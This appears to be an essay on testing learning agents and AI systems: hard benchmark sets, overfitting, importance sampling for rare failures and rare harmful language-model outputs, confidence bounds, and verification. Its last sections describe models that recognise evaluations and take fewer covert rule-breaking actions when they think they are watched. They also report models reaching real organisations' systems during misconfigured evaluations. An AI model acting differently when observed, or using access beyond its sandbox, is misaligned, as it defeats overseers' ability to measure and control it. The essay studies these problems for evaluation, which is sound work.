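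The filter also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed, and some of these questions may have had wrong answers. Designers who use any failure search need to check each environment for faults before adding it to a benchmark.

### Keeping a hard set fair

Searching against several algorithms reduces the bias, especially if the algorithms work in different ways. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several adversaries for this reason, though they did not test the idea. They also advise against using the adversary to measure how hard the resulting set is.

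Designers can also score each algorithm only on environments where other algorithms failed. In the maze example, A would be scored on the 90 mazes where B or C fails and would succeed in 89% of them. B and C would get the same score on their own sets. If A is a modified version of B, the designers should also leave out B's failures when scoring A, since a shared origin was enough to lower scores in the language-model experiment. An algorithm's score then omits failures that only it has, so the developers of A still need their own list of those. The worst-α% measure also treats algorithms alike, because it scores each one on its own worst environments.

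A random sample alongside the hard set shows how algorithms do in the family as a whole, whatever the hard set contains. The two scores should stay separate. If the designers combine a random sample with the 90 mazes where A or B fails and give each half of the weight, A scores 70% and C scores 92%. Reported separately, A and C both score 95% on the random sample, while A scores 44% and C scores 89% on the hard set. A reader who also knows that the designers searched for mazes where A or B fails, but not for mazes where C fails, can see why the hard-set scores differ.

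### Why a fixed set wears out

Developers can overfit to a benchmark even when every test is a new training run. Suppose they try 50 versions of an algorithm on the same 100 mazes, and each version has a true success rate of 90%. The highest-scoring version will get about 96% by luck. If they publish that version, the benchmark will show a false improvement of six points. On 100 new mazes from the same family, its expected score is 90%. Developers can also adjust an algorithm to suit particular mazes, and testing on new mazes reveals this too. *Building2Building* (2026) gives repeated testing on the same benchmarks as a reason to create new environments for reinforcement learning.

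Drawing new test environments from a family no longer helps once developers have trained on the family as a whole. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how this can happen in ARC, a series of benchmarks made of visual puzzles. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind, solve them and check the answers, then trains the model on the correct solutions and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, a hidden test set from the same family contains little that is new to the model, even though no one has leaked it.

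ARC Prize believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two versions of ARC. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning even though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much seeing them raised its score.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, therefore has 25 public games and 110 private ones designed to differ from them. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models and half are for a competition. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on the public games but treats these results as evidence about those games only.

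The hidden games were made different from the public ones, but they are also harder, so a lower score on them could reflect either overfitting or difficulty. To measure overfitting alone, researchers need a hidden set that matches the public one. ARC-AGI-2's sets were a closer match. The solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) scored 76.1% on public puzzles and 72.9% on hidden ones. However, the model couldn't call tools on the hidden test, which ran during a period of server problems, and either condition could have contributed to the gap. A small gap also doesn't rule out training on the whole family of puzzles, which would raise both scores.

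Fresh sampling also makes old results harder to compare with new ones. If a new algorithm runs on this year's mazes and an older one ran on last year's, their scores may differ partly because the mazes do. Designers can rerun the older algorithm on the new mazes, but when every test is a training run, this may use much of the compute that a small benchmark was meant to save.

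## Estimating how often failures occur

Moss and colleagues' adaptive search made the runway detector fail in 57% of its runs, although the detector would fail in only about 0.6% of typical landings. A developer deciding whether to use the detector needs the 0.6% figure, because the 57% depends on which cases the search tested. A better search would have raised the 57% with the same detector.

Some of the failures may not be the system's fault. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a manual analysis of 192 crashes that one search tool produced. Other vehicles caused 151 of them.

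A failure rate is an average over environments, so it depends on how often each environment comes up. Suppose an agent fails half the time in 2% of a family of environments and once in 1,000 episodes in the rest. If every environment is equally likely, the failure rate is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 1.1%. If the failure-prone environments make up 10% of those that users meet, the same agent fails 5.1% of the time. A tester therefore has to say which distribution a rate refers to, such as equal weight on every environment in the family or the mix that users met last year.

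### Importance sampling

Drawing tests at random from the stated distribution gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but 100 random tests of this agent produce one failure on average, and a third of the time they produce none. Importance sampling lets the tester concentrate on risky environments and correct for that choice afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of environment x under the stated distribution and q(x) the probability that the tester picks it. Each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests. For example, if the tester picks an environment three times as often as it occurs, a failure there counts as a third.

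The estimate is correct on average because q cancels. The tester picks x with probability q(x), sees a failure with probability f(x) and adds p(x)/q(x) when it does. On average, x therefore contributes p(x)f(x), which is its share of the true rate. This works for any q that assigns a nonzero probability to every environment where the agent can fail.

The variance depends on q only through the average squared weight, Σ p(x)²f(x)/q(x). At the minimum, moving a few tests from one environment to another must not change this sum, so p(x)²f(x)/q(x)² must be the same for every environment. The q that minimizes the variance is therefore proportional to p(x)√f(x).

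The square root appears because outcomes are random. If each environment always led to the same result, f would be 0 or 1, and it would be best to test only the environments that fail. When outcomes vary, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result is roughly √f for small f. An environment that fails 100 times as often as another is therefore about ten times as noisy and needs ten times as many tests. Sampling in proportion to p(x)f(x) concentrates too heavily on the worst environments. If every environment has some chance of failing, the resulting estimate has exactly the same variance as one from random sampling.

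| | Bad region | Rest of the family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the family | 2% | 98% |
| Chance of failure | 50% | 0.1% |
| Share × √(chance of failure) | 0.0141 | 0.0310 |
| Best share of tests | 31% | 69% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.064 | 1.43 |

With these shares, the agent fails in 16% of tests. Weighting the failures recovers the true rate: 0.31 × 0.5 × 0.064 + 0.69 × 0.001 × 1.43 = 1.1%. Random sampling needs about 5.7 times as many tests as importance sampling for the same precision. For a standard error of a fifth of the true rate, importance sampling needs about 400 tests and random sampling needs about 2,250.

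The saving is large only if a small part of the family causes most of the failures. In the maze family used earlier, training runs fail 60% of the time in the 20 bad mazes and 5% of the time in the ordinary ones. About 80% of all failed runs therefore come from ordinary mazes, and the best possible q saves only about 10% of the runs.

### Failure rates in driving and humanoid control

In practice, the tester doesn't know f. Uesato and colleagues replaced it with the predictor that they had trained on failures from earlier in training, here written f̂:

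1. Draw a random starting condition from the stated distribution.
2. Keep it with probability √f̂, and otherwise draw again.
3. Run the agent. If it fails, add 1/√f̂ to a running total.
4. After the last run, divide the total by the number of runs and multiply by the average of √f̂ over a very large number of random starts. Computing this average takes no further runs of the agent.

Errors in f̂ affect the precision of the result but do not bias it, as long as f̂ is never zero where the agent can fail. The method also allows exponents other than one half. A larger exponent may work better if f̂ overestimates failure, and a smaller one if it underestimates it.

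They measured how many episodes each method needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. They estimated the true rates from millions of random episodes.

| Task | Random sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor saved much less here than in the search for a single failure, because estimating the failure rate requires sampling all the important weaknesses rather than finding just one.

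A developer can also use failure rates to choose among agents. Uesato and colleagues tried this on their 50 saved versions of the humanoid agent. With random testing, 36 of the 50 had not failed by the end of the evaluation, so the researchers could put an upper limit on those versions' failure rates but could not rank them. Splitting 500,000 episodes among 50 versions gives each 10,000, and an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes has a 91% chance of completing 10,000 without falling. With importance sampling, the researchers quickly eliminated the weak versions and selected one more than three times as reliable as the one they selected with random testing.

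### When the predictor misses a failure region

An unbiased estimate can still be too low most of the time. Suppose the predictor in the example flags only half of the bad region and rates the other half as safe as the rest of the family. If the tester runs 100 tests, there is a 61% chance that no failure comes from outside the flagged half. The estimate is then typically about 0.5%, less than half the true rate of 1.1%. In most other cases, a single failure with a large weight raises the estimate to about 1.7%. The estimates would still average 1.1% over many repetitions, but the tester runs the procedure only once.

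The usual error bars do not reveal the problem. With nine failures from the recognised half and none from elsewhere, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 0.8%, which excludes the true rate.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can happen even with many tests. Its example is a system that fails when a normally distributed disturbance is either very high or very low. If the system fails above 4 standard deviations or below −3, its failure rate is about 1 in 720. A tester who knows only about the high failures might centre the tests on 4. Only about one test in a trillion would then fall below −3, so the estimate would settle near 1 in 32,000. That is 44 times too low, yet the measured error would look reasonable.

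To avoid this, they estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. A classifier treats conditions as failures unless earlier results suggest they are safe, and importance sampling then estimates the probability of everything it marks as a failure. If the classifier is poor, the bound is too high instead of too low. The guarantee requires that harsher conditions never turn a failure into a success, which may not hold for a learned agent. Li and colleagues found that several self-driving systems passed a difficult scenario but failed an easier version of it.

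Predictors trained on weaker agents tend to overestimate failure, which reduces the risk of missing a region where the agent fails. As a further safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random sampling alongside importance sampling. If random sampling finds several failures, the tester uses its estimate, and otherwise uses the one from importance sampling.

### The worst environment found

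Testers often report the failure rate in the worst environment as well as the overall rate. As with the worst-α% measure, this rate is partly due to bad luck, so it tends to overstate the true rate, and by more when more environments are tested. Suppose every maze in a family has a true failure rate of 20%, and the tester trains with five seeds in each. On average, the worst of 20 mazes will show a failure rate of 57%, the worst of 100 will show 70%, and the worst of 1,000 will show 85%.

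Rerunning the worst maze with new seeds removes this bias only if the tester leaves out the original results. If all five original runs failed and one of five new runs fails, the pooled failure rate is 60%, while the rate from the new runs alone is 20%. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate, but chance does not systematically push the estimate up or down.

The opposite bias affects the choice of the best agent. Two of the 50 humanoid versions never fell in 160,000 episodes of extra testing, and Uesato and colleagues assigned each a failure rate of 1 in 160,000 rather than zero.

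### Very rare responses from language models

Small failure rates matter for language models because people use them so much. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a one-in-a-million response would occur about 2,500 times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

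To estimate such rates with fewer samples, they altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They then sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This is importance sampling over answers instead of environments. The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could measure a rate of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. It requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the model that judges the answers affect the estimate.

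Importance sampling can also estimate a probability as zero when the event is possible. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied inputs that make small models produce a particular word, with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. For the rarest words, searches over inputs often found no such input, so the estimate was zero.

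Splitting breaks a rare event into a sequence of more likely stages and multiplies their probabilities. If an event requires six stages, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has been reached, its probability is one in a million, but the tester only has to measure chances of one in ten. Parulekar and Liu apply this idea to a model's internal activations. Their method was often more accurate than the best earlier one, which tended to overestimate rare probabilities. But the earlier method did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, as a developer worried about catastrophic failures might want.

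Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, split partly written answers instead. At intervals, their method copies answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event and drops some of the others. The copies share the original's weight, so an answer with weight 0.01 might become ten copies with weight 0.001 each. The estimate is unbiased however the method chooses which answers to copy, but choosing poorly makes it noisier. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* (2021) shows that splitting, too, can underestimate a rate without any warning sign.

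### Forecasting from a small sample of requests

These methods estimate the risk of one request at a time, but a developer also wants to know about requests that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest requests in a small sample:

1. For each request, estimate the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour.
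2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests with a higher score.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to predict the score of the riskiest request among n, then convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose failure probabilities start at 1 in 10⁶ for the riskiest 1% of requests and at 1 in 10⁴ for the riskiest 0.1%. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Repeating that cut gives forecasts of 1 in 10^2.67 (about 1 in 460) for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1 in 10^1.78 (about 1 in 60) for the worst of 100,000.

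Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were very large, and the average error was a factor of about 50. They were too low 34% of the time. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave an average error of a factor of about 250 and forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

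Most of these tests measured the probability of one specified harmful text, which takes little computation but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The forecast assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the sample. Even small changes in wording can change the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the riskiest rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the increase, but in ordinary sampling the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner.

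They then used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the rest, and the forecasts were close. But they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both groups. Forecasting the risk of entirely new requests is harder, especially when users change their wording in response to the model's refusals.

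## What a finite set of tests can cover

A learning algorithm that succeeds in 100 out of 100 random mazes may still have a failure rate above zero. An algorithm that fails in one run out of 200 would get the same result 61% of the time.

If the failure rate is p, the chance of passing n random tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester can rule out any p that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n random tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

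For 100 runs the limit is 3%. The number of bad mazes this allows depends on how often runs in them fail. If every run in a bad maze fails and each of the 100 runs uses a different maze, as many as 28 of the 1,000 mazes could be bad. If only 60% of runs in bad mazes fail, nearly 50 could be bad.

The rule requires the tester to choose n in advance, draw the tests at random and leave the system unchanged. A tester who keeps running tests until 100 in a row succeed will eventually get that streak from any algorithm that sometimes succeeds. If the developers fix a fault halfway through, the earlier successes came from a different system and no longer count.

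### One failure in 100 million miles

Uesato and colleagues consider a car maker for which a single crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. A 100-million-mile test is too short to show that a car meets this standard, because a car that averages one crash every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of finishing the test without a crash. For 95% confidence, the car has to drive 300 million miles without a crash.

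*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula to road deaths. In 2013, US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The formula gives 64 million miles for 50% confidence, a level that car makers sometimes use for components, and 422 million for 99%. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

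By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the first calculation, but not without serious crashes. The company reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%, which implies that about three occurred. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. It added about 50 million miles in the latest quarter, and at that pace it would reach 8.8 billion in about 43 years. Crashes with any injury are more common. Waymo has had about 180, or 0.67 per million miles, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%.

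### Grids and smoothness

The rule of three limits how often an algorithm fails but gives no information about where. To find every failure region wider than ε, a tester could run a grid of environments spaced ε apart. If each parameter ranges from 0 to 1, the grid needs about 1/ε values of each, and so about (1/ε)^d tests for d parameters. With a spacing of 0.1, three parameters take 1,000 tests and six take a million. Indago's parking task has 24, which would take 10^24 tests. At one test per millisecond, they would last more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. (Covering arrays need far fewer tests because they cover only combinations of a few parameters at a time.)

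Random tests can also become less likely to hit a failure region as the number of parameters grows. A region that spans a fifth of every parameter's range fills 0.8% of a space with three parameters, but only about 2 × 10^−17 of a space with 24.

One test can cover many environments if the tester knows how much the success rate can change between similar ones. Suppose the rate changes by at most 0.2 when each parameter moves by up to one level, and a rate below 0.5 counts as a failure. If the algorithm has a success rate of 0.9 in one maze, the rate can't fall below 0.5 in any maze within two levels, so that test covers five levels of each parameter. Two values of each parameter can then cover all ten levels, and a success rate of 0.9 in each of the resulting 2³ = 8 mazes would prove that the algorithm succeeds in all 1,000. If the rate in those eight mazes were 0.6, the tests would cover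 no other mazes.

The tester also has to establish the 90% success rate. It takes 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a success rate is above 90%, so the eight mazes would need 232 runs. Five successes out of five show only that the rate is above 55%, which is too close to the threshold to cover even the neighbouring mazes. With 24 parameters, this method needs far fewer tests than a full grid, but it still needs 2^24, or about 17 million.

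The tests cannot confirm the smoothness bound, because a narrow failure region between two tested mazes would leave both results unchanged. The bound has to come from knowledge of the system, and learning algorithms often violate any useful bound, as the bsuite agent did when its memory failed beyond 30 steps. When only one sequence of actions earns a reward, a few extra steps can make the reward almost impossible to find by chance. An agent that never finds a reward has nothing to learn from, so a small increase in difficulty can prevent learning.

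### Passing a hard test and failing an easy one

Another way to extend a test result is to assume that a system that passes a hard test will pass every easier one. For example, a car may have to merge in front of an approaching vehicle and then stop behind a stationary one. If the car succeeds when the approaching vehicle is 30 metres from the merge point and the stationary one is 15 metres past it, the car should also succeed whenever both distances are longer. A few tests at the limit of what is possible would then cover all the easier cases.

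Li and colleagues tested the assumption that an autopilot that passes a harder case will also pass easier ones. Of eight open-source autopilots, five failed some easier cases after passing harder ones. These failures made up 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the affected scenarios. They occurred in all four autopilots that use a neural network for the whole driving task and in one of the four built from separate modules.

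Most of the autopilots also behaved inconsistently within a single manoeuvre. The Carla autopilot crossed a junction safely in one test. When the researchers started a new test partway along the same path, with all the vehicles at the same positions and the car at the same speed as at that point in the first test, it accelerated less and crashed. Seven of the eight autopilots braked inconsistently. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 metres per second than when it had slowed to that speed from 30. A successful test therefore doesn't guarantee that the autopilot would succeed if it started from a situation partway through that test.

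### The no-free-lunch theorem

All these shortcuts assume that the result in one environment is evidence about others. Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem (1997) describes what happens without that assumption. For finite sets of environments and possible results, it states that if every way of assigning results to environments is equally likely, any two searches that never repeat an environment have the same probability of producing any given sequence of results. The two searches are therefore equally likely to find a failure within a given number of runs.

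If an algorithm can pass or fail in each of three mazes, there are eight possible patterns of results. One search tests maze A and then maze B. Another tests A, then B if the algorithm failed in A or C if it passed. Both searches find at least one failure in six of the eight patterns and none in the other two, so choosing the second maze based on the first result has no benefit.

The theorem also holds if the tester knows that exactly 20 of the 1,000 mazes are bad, but every set of 20 is equally likely to be the bad ones. There are about 3 × 10^41 such sets, and every way of choosing 50 different mazes to test misses all the bad ones for 35% of these sets.

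It no longer holds if the bad mazes form a single block like the one described earlier. Such a block can be in only 486 places, and 50 evenly spaced runs hit it wherever it is. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out efficient search in families where failures cluster. But it does imply that a search that beats random testing must rely on some structure in the family, and may do worse than random testing where that structure is absent.

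### Estimating what remains unfound

Good–Turing estimation uses the results of random tests to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new failure mode. It divides the number of modes that have appeared only once by the number of tests run.

We can see why by removing one test from the record and treating it as the next one. It reveals a new mode only if no other test found that mode. The share of tests that meet this condition is the number of modes seen exactly once divided by the number of tests.

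Suppose 1,000 random episodes produce 30 failures. One mode accounts for 15 of them, another for nine and a third for two, and four more modes appear once each. The chance that the next episode reveals a new mode is about 4/1,000, or 0.4%. If the developers fix all seven known modes without creating others, the failure rate should fall from 3% to about 0.4%. A related formula from ecology, Chao's estimator, gives an approximate minimum for the number of unseen modes. It is the square of the number of modes seen once, divided by double the number seen twice, which here is 4²/(2 × 1) = 8.

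Both estimates depend on how the tester groups failures. Of ProbeAgent's 1,244 failures, 361 were alone in their group. If the 1,244 were a random sample, the Good–Turing estimate would give a 29% chance that the next failure needs a new group, but coarser groups would lower that figure. After n tests with no failures, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, although by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n.

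Adaptive search can make the estimate far too low. Suppose 100 random tests find two modes once each, which gives an estimate of 2%. The search then runs 900 variations of those two failures and finds both modes again. Both have now appeared more than once, so the estimate falls to zero, even though the search has tested nothing beyond variations of known failures. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) examines a different source of bias, in software-testing tools that alter a program's inputs and keep those that reach new code. Such a tool gets better at finding errors as it runs, so estimates based on its earlier results understated the remaining risk.

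A tester can reduce this bias by reserving some tests for random sampling. The estimate is then the fraction of random tests that found a mode no other test has found.

### Parameters, behaviours and the world

A set of tests can cover every parameter and still exercise little of a system's behaviour. In an example from Li and colleagues, two cars approach a merge at the same speed and collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by 10 metres or less. If both distances vary at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that ignores all other traffic passes 81% of the tests. When a car passes 100 of these tests, only about 19 required it to react, so the upper limit on its failure rate when it must react is about 15%, rather than the 3% it would be if all 100 had required a reaction. The tester can identify the tests that require a reaction in advance by checking which ones a car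 that never changes its speed would fail.

Even tests that cover both parameters and behaviours are limited to conditions that the family's designer thought to vary. If the maze program always builds walls that stay still, a million mazes will not show how an agent handles moving ones. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) notes that it hardly ever snows where the company operates. Waymo already had a long record on city streets when, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), it paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites.

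The test set-up itself can contain a condition that testers do not think to vary. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had reached the systems of real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. A tester who assumes that an evaluation is isolated has no reason to vary the isolation, so the results do not show what the agent does when it can reach real systems.

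No statistical method can estimate the risk from conditions that never vary in the tests. But a tester can list what the environment program keeps constant, such as the number of goals or the shape of the grid, and change each in a few extra tests. This reveals some failures outside the original family of environments, but only for constants that the tester notices.

### Agents that recognise a test

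Testers cannot easily vary the fact that the agent is in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked language models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. That model is more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Recognising a test matters if it changes how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they were more aware of being tested, and more when they were less aware.

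More tests from the same family do not solve this problem. Suppose an agent recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves 1% of the time when it believes a situation is real. It will misbehave in about one test in 10,000. There is a 37% chance that 10,000 tests show no misbehaviour, in which case the rule of three puts the rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. In real use, the rate is 1% if the agent never mistakes real use for a test. Running more tests would give a more precise estimate of the one-in-10,000 rate, but would not move the estimate closer to 1%.

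To reduce the gap, the tester has to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, for example by building them from records of real tasks. The tester can then ask the agent, or a separate classifier, to tell the two apart. If neither does better than chance, the agent is less likely to distort the results by recognizing a test, although it may still notice something the check missed.

### What formal verification can prove

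Formal verification proves that a system has some property for every input in a defined set. It needs no sampling, so the rule of three doesn't apply.

For mazes with at most 676 states, like those described earlier, the proof can be a complete check. If a trained policy always takes the same action in a given state, and that action always has the same result, a program can follow the policy from every state. Each path either reaches the goal or returns to an earlier state and loops forever. Checking all 1,000 mazes takes at most 676,000 steps. If actions sometimes fail at random, the program can calculate the exact chance of reaching the goal by solving one equation per state.

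Sensor readings can take too many values to check one by one, but a program can check a whole range at once. Suppose one unit of a neural network computes max(0, 2x − z), where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and z between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2x lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If a robot turns away from a wall whenever this output exceeds 0.4, it will turn for every reading in those ranges.

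In larger networks, ranges calculated this way quickly become too wide to prove anything. For example, x minus x is always zero, but if x has a range 0.2 wide, treating the two copies as separate ranges gives anything from −0.2 to 0.2. A more exact method considers whether each unit's output is zero or positive, but 300 units have 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to avoid checking most of them and proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units and five inputs. These networks are far smaller than a modern language model.

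A proof also depends on its description of the environment. Li and colleagues can calculate which merges are safe only if they know how quickly the car accelerates and brakes, so the result may not hold on an icy road.

Proving that a learning algorithm succeeds is even harder, because the proof has to cover training. If the random seed is a 32-bit number, each maze has about 4.3 billion possible training runs. A developer can instead train one policy and verify it, but the proof doesn't extend to policies trained with other seeds.
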